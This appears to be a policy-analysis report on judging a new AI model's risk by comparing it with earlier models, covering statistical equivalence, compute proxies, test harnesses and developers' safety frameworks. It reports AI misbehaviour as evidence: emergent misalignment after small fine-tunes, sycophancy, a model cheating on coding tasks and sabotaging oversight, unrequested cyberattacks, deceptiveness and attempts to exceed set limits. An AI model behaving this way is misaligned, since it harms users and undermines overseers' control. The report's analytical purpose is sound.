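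Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because, if successive updates push each ability in a consistent direction, the distances between versions add up to the total distance from the original model. Suppose a developer treats any distance below 1 as immaterial and releases four updates, each of which raises the first ability by 0.5. Each update passes when compared with the previous version, but the last version is 2 away from the original. The developer would notice this by comparing each version with the original.

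Profiles have been good at predicting how models perform on unfamiliar kinds of task, which is useful because criminals' tasks will differ from the tests. However, profiles can miss narrow gains, such as a model becoming much better at writing ransomware without a noticeable change in its broad abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to know whether a general-purpose model has changed in general, but it is harder to accept for an analyst studying one specific risk.

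A profile of capabilities also omits propensities. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding them but leave the details to future work.

### Agreement on individual questions

Two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. Analysts can detect this by comparing the models' answers question by question.

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. This share is high for any two accurate models, even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each model has 80% accuracy, they will both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions by chance and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68%. Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used to compare image-recognition systems with people, corrects for this:

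chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 90% of questions, the result is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which means their agreement is about 69% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For two models with 95% accuracy, chance agreement would be 90.5%, so if they agreed on 90% of questions, they would agree slightly less often than unrelated models would.

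Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, and it ignores how confident the models were. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to fix both problems. For each multiple-choice question, CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is calculated for two unrelated models that have the same average probabilities of being right as the real ones and spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then combines observed and chance agreement with the same formula as error consistency.

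The first correction can make a large difference. Suppose the two 80% models answer questions with four options, and both are wrong on 15% of the questions, choosing the same wrong option on 5% and different ones on 10%. Error consistency is still 0.69. Under a version of CAPA that uses only the chosen answers, the models agree on 80% of the questions, compared with about 65% expected by chance, which gives a score of about 0.42.

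Using probabilities helps when models are nearly undecided. A model that gives two options 49% and 51% is almost identical to one that gives them 51% and 49%, although the two would choose different answers. But using probabilities makes the scale harder to read, because a value of 1 requires both models to be completely certain. If a model assigns 80% probability to the right answer and 20% to the wrong one on every two-option question, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 68%, the same as the agreement expected by chance, so CAPA is 0. A developer should therefore calculate the old model's CAPA with itself and use that as the benchmark for "no change".

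Pacchiardi and colleagues describe CAPA as a possible way to detect narrow changes. Its use in risk analysis is limited because it was designed for multiple-choice questions, and the most informative tests of dangerous capabilities are often agent tasks. Goel and colleagues suggest extending it to tests with free answers but do not try this.

High agreement can also hide the change that matters most. A new model might give the same answers as the old one on every easy and moderate question, but solve many of the hardest ones for the first time. If the hardest questions make up 5% of the test, the two models will still agree on at least 95% of it.

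When a third model grades the two being compared, its similarity to one of them can distort the measured difference. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). The preference remained after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy. A developer that uses its own model to grade two versions could therefore mismeasure the difference between them if one resembles the grader more.

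### Why "no significant difference" is not similarity

Developers often use a significance test to check whether the difference between two scores could easily have arisen by chance. A non-significant result doesn't show that the models are similar, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

Suppose a developer gives the same 400 questions to both models. The results are invented.

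| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 280 | 40 |
| New model wrong | 28 | 52 |

The new model scores 80% and the old one 77%. Only the 68 questions on which they differ affect the gap, because the other 332 contribute equally to both scores. If *b* is the number that only the new model got right, *c* the number that only the old model got right, and *n* the total, then:

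gain = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Here the gain is 12 ÷ 400, or 3 percentage points. The standard error is √67.64 ÷ 400, or about 2.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −1 to 7 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes gains of up to about 7 points.

The developer should have decided before the test how large a gain would be immaterial, a threshold called the equivalence margin. If the margin is 2 points, the developer can claim similarity only if the whole plausible range of gains lies below 2. The upper end is 7, so these results do not support that claim, but they don't show that the new model is materially more capable either.

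For a dangerous capability, a developer claiming that the new model is no more capable needs to check only the upper end of the range estimated for the difference between the two models. For a test of safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, the developer would need to check the lower end.

Using the significance test instead would reward a developer for testing less. With 100 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −5 to 11 points, and the developer could again report no significant difference. A very large test could find a significant difference between models that are equivalent under a 2-point margin. If the new model gained 0.5 points on 40,000 questions, for example, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9 points.

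Comparing the models question by question makes the test more precise. An analyst who had only the two overall scores, and treated them as coming from separate sets of questions, would get an interval of about −3 to 9. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for the individual answers as well as the totals.

Even so, showing equivalence takes many questions. If the two models were truly equal but disagreed on 17% of questions, the developer would need about 3,300 questions for an 80% chance of showing that they are within the 2-point margin. Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles in SaferAI's studies, has 40, so a single extra success adds 2.5 points and exceeds the margin. Running each puzzle many times would reduce randomness in the results, but it would not show how the models compare on other puzzles. For agent tasks, a developer will usually have to accept a wider margin or support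 the comparison with other evidence.

### Compute and data as proxies

A developer may want to know whether a change to a model is likely to matter before paying to run thousands of test questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider several proxies: the cost of the change, the computing power (compute) it used, the amount and variety of data, and technical measures of the change's strength, such as the number of parameters altered.

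None of these measures covers every kind of change. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision, can change behaviour but uses no new data and very little compute. Better prompting and new tools do not change the weights, so a measure of change to the model would not capture their effect.

The same amount of compute can also change a model by different amounts, depending on the method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for instance, fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, which takes much less compute than changing all of the model's weights. Adding knowledge or skills to a model is also much harder than removing them. If the same is true of a trained habit of refusing harmful requests, a modification that uses little compute could remove an important safeguard.

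For these reasons, Pacchiardi and colleagues want researchers to check each proxy by experiment. Researchers would choose one way of altering a model, such as quantisation, apply it to several models at different strengths, and measure how much their capability profiles change. If the strength of the alteration reliably predicts the change in the profile, a regulator could use it to set a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues have not run these experiments, and they doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

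The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a proxy for how much a modification changes a model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

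The criterion doesn't apply to a developer's updates to its own model. The Commission made it relative because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities and generality, and expects few modifications to meet the criterion for now.

The criterion is a reasonable, simple way to identify companies that have effectively built a new model, but it would be a poor test of similarity in risk, because a small change can be important. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and someone fine-tunes it on 3 million more (6,000 examples of 500 tokens each). For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning uses about 0.00003% of the original compute, or about a millionth of what the criterion requires.

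### Small changes with wide effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning of about this size can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the training. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

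Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for wrong answers but gave it no examples to copy.

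Other researchers have found large effects in models with public weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. Each rate comes from 1,344 answers to questions outside the subject of the training. Such experiments need few resources. Every fine-tuning run in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a single GPU.

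The subject matter of the training data is also an unreliable proxy for how far two models differ. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found web documents that seemed related to the misaligned behaviour, many of them stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers based on the same content did. A developer that reviewed only the subject matter could not have told the two datasets apart.

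Fine-tuning on apparently respectable data can cause some misalignment too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Answers that users had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. Across the datasets they studied, misalignment also increased in most cases as models learned their training data more closely. How well a model has learned the new data may therefore be a better warning sign than the amount of compute used for fine-tuning, although learning good data well is not dangerous.

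The size of the effect depends on details that a developer could easily overlook. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but questioned how robust it is. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment. Wang and colleagues, for example, used 200 harmless examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similar recovery after 40 examples, but their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a short round of corrective training has restored the old model's behaviour.

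Their results also show how a comparison could miss the problem. StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, gave no strong sign of misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its answers to harmful questions changed little. A developer that compared only refusal rates might have judged the two versions equivalent. Zhang and colleagues found that some innocent questions produced far worse answers than others, so a short list of them could also miss the problem.

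Comparing the models' internals may help. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that became stronger after fine-tuning, and found one associated with toxic characters. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and it sometimes revealed that a training method was causing misalignment before their ordinary tests did. However, Rao and colleagues found that a different internal signal, a sudden change of direction in the weights during fine-tuning, did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

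Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce misalignment, so the results don't show how often ordinary updates cause it. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a small change can be harmful, so although using a lot of compute is a good reason to test a model thoroughly, using only a little doesn't justify skipping those tests.

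### Testing under the same conditions

A direct comparison of two models is valid only if the difference in their scores comes from the models themselves. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra showed how much the test set-up can contribute to that difference.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and goals by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it finishes compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

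| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from runs at different levels of reasoning effort. When effort is the same in both harnesses, the same model's scores differ by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 points at low effort.

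OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score in its claim that Astra had saturated the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people then compared this score with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

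The Standard harness may not be the right basis for judging risk, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of long histories. When OpenAI changed those two settings to match its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but people who misuse its models can also use the better settings. The 38.3% can't be compared directly with Astra's 99.9%, because ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, semi-private set of games.

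Testing two models in a common harness shows how they compare with the same basic tools. Testing each model with the features its developer built for it shows more of what users can get from it. A developer comparing two models for risk should do both, because one model may benefit much more from a better harness. If the new model equals the old one in a basic harness but is far ahead in a good one, the second result matters more for judging the risk of criminal misuse.

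A developer comparing two models needs to match more than the budget. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run scored higher than the Standard run even though it cost less, about $17,000 against $26,000. The developer also needs to match the number of attempts, the tools, the state of the safeguards and the grading method. An old score from a company's records will often come from a test that differed in at least one of these. Rerunning the old model costs more, but without a rerun the developer may be measuring progress in its own testing methods instead of the difference between the models.

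### What a general index can show

An index can place two models on a common scale even when they have not taken the same tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produces the Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, then gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

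An index like this helps identify comparisons that deserve suspicion. If a new model is 10 points above the proposed reference, it is probably better at a wide range of tasks, and the developer would need strong evidence that none of those tasks matters to the risk. Because the index combines many tests, it is also less sensitive to a fault in any one of them.

A small gap is much weaker evidence that two models are equally dangerous. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (2024), a tutorial on this general kind of statistical model, notes that a single ability rarely accounts for everything a system does on complex tasks. Two models could both score 150 even if one is better at writing essays and the other at finding software flaws. The index also doesn't measure propensities.

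Separate indices for particular fields help with part of this. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, meaning it does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch has also built an index for cybersecurity. Its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. The cyber index is much closer to a specific danger than the general index. But most of its benchmarks test exploits, so it would reveal less about a model that had improved mainly at phishing.

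The size of a gap is also hard to interpret. Epoch treats its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps, as they do for IQ. Epoch agrees that other quantities need not rise linearly with the index. When it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that basis, the same 5-point gain could take one model from 2-hour to 4-hour tasks and another from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks. If a dangerous project takes a skilled person 30 hours, only the second gain would bring it within the model's time horizon.

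### Equal score gaps and unequal risks

Individual tests have the same problem. Suppose a model must complete all ten steps of an attack without help, and has the same independent chance of completing each. If its chance per step rises from 40% to 45%, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 0.01% to 0.03%. If its chance per step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 35% to 60%. Both are gains of 5 points on a test of single steps, but a developer could reasonably ignore only the first.

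Scores near the top of a benchmark can also hide a large gain in capability. Epoch describes the relationship between capability and score as an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a benchmark with a steep curve is sensitive only within a narrow range of capability. On one standard form of the curve, an improvement that would raise a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 97% to only 98.9%. The second gain would fall within a 2-point equivalence margin, even though the underlying improvement is the same.

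A fixed margin in percentage points is therefore hard to defend. A better approach is to decide how much extra risk would be immaterial, then find the corresponding difference in score using expert estimates like those SaferAI collected for different levels of benchmark performance. Those estimates are uncertain, so the margin should be smaller where the estimated risk rises steeply.

The margin also depends on how close the models are to the dangerous level. In the 400-question example, the new model scored 80%, and its true level could plausibly be as high as 84%. If experts thought that serious danger began at about 95%, the developer could accept that uncertainty. If they thought it began at 82%, the developer could not rule out that the new model had already reached that level, even though its score was not significantly different from the old model's 77%.

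## Comparing a new model with its developer's earlier ones

Developers now release new models so quickly that they often judge each one by comparing it with their own earlier models, whether or not they use the EU Code's categories. Between 30 June and 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Testing these four models one after another, each for the Code's suggested minimum time, would have taken longer than that period.

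### What triggers a new assessment

Until early 2026, Anthropic used a partly numerical test to decide when a new model needed a comprehensive assessment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way. A model qualified if its results in risk-relevant fields corresponded to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also qualified once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

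Each new model was compared with the last fully assessed one, so small increases in effective compute accumulated towards the limit. If each version had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth version after the assessed model would need a comprehensive assessment, because it would have about 5 times that model's effective compute (1.5⁴).

The interval was originally three months. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic lengthened it in 2024 because the shorter interval made teams run evaluations often instead of running more thorough ones and improving their methods.

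Version 3 of the policy replaced the test with two duties. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

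OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used similar wording. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applied to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards reports did not address. It also covered significant changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model needed another assessment only if they had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

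Under all these rules, the developer decides whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment. The rules also depend mainly on capability, so a model that has become less honest but not more capable might not trigger one.

The EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues, applies more broadly, at least for light tests. It requires developers to choose and justify "trigger points" for these tests, which they can define by time, computing power, stage of development, user access or affordances. The tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, but developers must consider the results when deciding whether to assess the model more deeply.

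A model may need retesting even when there is no new version of it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government body now called the AI Security Institute, includes new agent software and new jailbreaks among the reasons to retest.

### The case for testing what has changed

If a new version is nearly the same as the old one, the developer could predict the results of most repeated tests. Suppose a developer has 20 days for ten tests, which is two days each if the time is split evenly, and the new version differs mainly in how long it can work without supervision. If only three tests bear on that change, the developer could spend five and a half days on each of them and run half-day checks on the other seven.

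AISI described a version of this approach for its own work. It would begin with automated tests that take a few days. If these suggested a relevant increase in capability over the best previous models, it would spend one to two weeks on manual work, including some testing by specialists. A large jump, or a worrying result from the manual work, would justify several weeks of expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. AISI left open how reliably the light tests predict the results of the deeper ones, which would not be run if the light tests missed a dangerous change.

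Developers can also use the time saved on old tests to create better ones. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. These additions probably reveal more than rerunning a test that every recent model passes.

### Claude Opus 5.5

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that a developer can rely on comparison with earlier models more for some risks than for others.

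Comparison mattered most for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's threshold is a model that can substitute for the scarce experts otherwise needed to develop such weapons. It had decided that Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, did not meet the threshold because of certain weaknesses. Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and had not improved on several of those weaknesses, so Anthropic concluded that it did not meet the threshold either.

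Anthropic ran a set of evaluations on Opus 5.5 and used Mythos 5.1 to interpret the results. The weak point in the argument is the word "several". If Opus 5.5 improved on some of the other weaknesses, the argument also needs a reason why the remaining ones are enough to stop a determined team.

Opus 5.5 matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5.1 on automated AI research, so a comparison alone would not have shown that Opus 5.5 was below the threshold. Anthropic added more direct evidence. It judged that the model was far from able to replace its researchers, and its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

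METR (2026) also tested the model on five tasks before release. It had access for 10 business days, half the time the Code suggests. METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not assess alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the "low" rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment that it gave in its August Risk Report. It ran new behavioural tests on the model, so it carried over the overall verdict but not all of the evidence. The August verdict itself relied partly on earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with previous Anthropic models as one of four arguments that severe, hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with smaller models a poor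 guide.

The comparison led Anthropic to be more cautious about cyberattacks. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*, Opus 5 had launched with relatively loose restrictions because it was less able to exploit security flaws. Opus 5.5 equalled or outperformed both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Anthropic kept the same policy on what the filters should block, but made them about as hard to bypass as those on Fable 5.1, the more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5.1. It also temporarily widened the safety margin against jailbreaks.

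### Arguments from a stronger model

To assess the risks of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks remained low with current safeguards.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz accepts this conclusion for chemical and biological risks but regrets that Anthropic used the comparison as a reason to skip much of the manual testing. He thinks testers need the practice. Skipping tests also leaves a gap in the record, so if a later model behaves strangely, nobody can check whether Opus 4.8 had already started doing the same.

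He also warns about double counting. A developer might withhold one model because it is too dangerous, then release a second without extra precautions because it is less dangerous than the first. He does not think that happened here because, as he understands it, Anthropic's concern about Mythos Preview was limited to cyberattacks. But in such a case the first premise of the argument for comparison would be false, since the reference model's risk was never acceptable for public release.

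Models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in one dangerous capability, as the same pair shows. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. With safeguards off, however, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit for 70.8% of targets in the Firefox browser, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The comparison was safe because Opus 4.8, the newer model, was the weaker one. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 first and then judged Mythos Preview by the index alone, it would have seen a gain of less than 3 points and missed an eightfold increase in successful exploits.

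Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used Claude Fable 5 as the reference. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz finds it reasonable to infer that Opus 5 stays below the thresholds that the Mythos models had not crossed, provided someone has confirmed that its being half the price and somewhat faster doesn't change this. He also asks why Fable 5 needs stricter biological filters than Opus 5, which did slightly better than Mythos 5 in virology.

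Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks. Those are real differences, but better instructions or scaffolding might remove them. A developer that relies on such weaknesses should test whether users can work around them.

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July based on the reference model's rating for misalignment risk, then raised that rating in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to disclosures about incidents, not to test scores. A developer therefore needs a record of which models it has accepted by comparison with which, so that it knows to reconsider the others when it receives bad news about one.

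A model can be riskier than its predecessors even if it is less capable than its developer's best models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, but that its alignment risk was higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, although still very low. Comparing it only with Opus or Mythos models would not have shown that increase.

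OpenAI uses comparisons too. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately only where its extra computing power might matter, and otherwise relied on the results for GPT-5.5. This is sensible if OpenAI can tell in advance which risks depend on computing power. Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda* reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September, it devoted only a few lines to safety and described their restrictions as similar to GPT-6 Astra's. Similar restrictions don't show that the new models behave like Astra when the restrictions fail.

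### Successors that behaved differently

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's standard evaluations looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the other results.

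User approval was a particularly poor check because people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured the approval that the model had been trained to seek. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. Testing each change separately against the old version could also have missed it.

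GPT-6 Astra is a different case because it was also much more capable than its predecessor. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is more than a fourfold increase, but it doesn't show that Astra was four times as inclined to attack. To complete an attack, a model must attempt it and succeed. As an invented example, suppose both models attempt an attack in 40% of runs, and the older one succeeds in 16% of its attempts and the newer one in 73%. They would then complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, and the whole increase would come from capability. Counting attempts separately would show how much of the increase came from a change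 in propensity.

The combined figure still matters for estimating harm, because an unrequested attack does damage regardless of why such attacks became more common. A capability test would have shown that Astra was better at hacking, but not that it would hack outside its task.

A comparison can work when a developer measures behaviour, as OpenAI did with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company shelved the model because internal tests found deceptiveness and overreach that the small change in version number would not have suggested.

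Behaviour can also improve. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports that across about 2,000 scenarios, Opus 5.5 tried to exceed the limits set for it about 85% less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found only minor attempts, all of which the model had reported itself.

The same model did worse in other tests. Anthropic found that in long conversations it handled the topics of surveillance and influence operations worse than Opus 5, though it handled biological weapons better. When tested as a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An average across all these tests could look stable even if the risk moved from one kind of misuse to another.

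### Small steps that add up

How far small changes can add up unnoticed depends on the reference. Suppose a developer releases ten models, each scoring 2 points higher than the last, so that the tenth is 20 points above the original. Its rule is to run a full assessment whenever a new model is more than 5 points above its reference. The table compares three choices of reference:

| Reference model | Releases that need a full assessment | Largest gain without a new full assessment |
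|---|---|---|
| The previous release | None | 20 points |
| The last fully assessed model | 3rd, 6th and 9th | 4 points |
| The original model | 3rd to 10th | 4 points |

A developer that compares each new model with the previous release never repeats the full assessment, while one that compares each with the original model must repeat it for eight of the ten releases. Comparing each new model with the last one that had a full assessment gives the same protection with three assessments, so it is the best of these rules for most purposes. Anthropic's old test worked this way.

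Risk can grow faster than evaluation scores. If each release raises the risk by 10%, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6. If a developer is 95% sure that each change is immaterial, and its errors are independent, it should be only about 60% sure that all ten are immaterial.

Real releases are less regular. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Opus 5 scored 162.1. If the scores are comparable across the three system cards, the first increase was 1.4 points and the second was 6.6. Someone who had seen only the first increase might have expected the next to be small too.

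Anthropic has tried comparing new models with a fixed earlier one. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic explains that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research had come to depend on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It published the first of these reports, for Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The promise was easy to check because the reference model stayed the same as new models were released. As models improve, however, such a rule comes to cover every new frontier model, and the comparison no longer saves any work.

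Under the trigger in Anthropic's current policy, a new model requires a separate risk analysis only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, including in system cards. If each card covers a model slightly more capable than the last, the threshold rises each time, and a long series of small gains might never require a separate analysis.

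The regular Risk Report limits this problem because Anthropic must use it to estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, not just the change since the last model. Small gains can therefore build up for at most six months before someone has to look at the total, though that is long enough for several releases. The policy lets Anthropic analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

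### Whether an accepted model can become a reference

The EU Code seems to prevent this, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. If a model was accepted by comparison and its reference model later stops qualifying, the developer must find another or complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. This suggests that the skipped parts still count as part of the full assessment, so a model that skipped them has not completed it.

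A developer that claims to have completed every required part can point out that the Code requires outside evaluators "unless" the model is similarly safe or safer. It might also cite the allowance for reusing earlier assessments, but that covers "the model's previous systemic risk assessments", which most naturally means assessments of the same model. A chain of partly assessed models would also work against the Code's purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and the Code includes an instruction to interpret it in light of that purpose.

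The text is less clear about a model that used the exemption for only one risk. Reference status applies to each risk separately, so a model accepted by comparison for cyberattacks but fully assessed for biological weapons might be a reference for biological weapons. But the condition requiring a full assessment refers to "the systemic risks" in the plural, which could mean that the model must have been fully assessed for all of them.

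Either way, the developer can keep comparing new models with the same fully assessed original. Ten releases could all qualify only if each stayed close to the original, which rules out the 20-point rise in the example.

### Medical devices approved by likeness

American medical-device regulators have used a similar method for decades. Under a route called 510(k), a manufacturer can sell a new device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. A stricter route, premarket approval, usually requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

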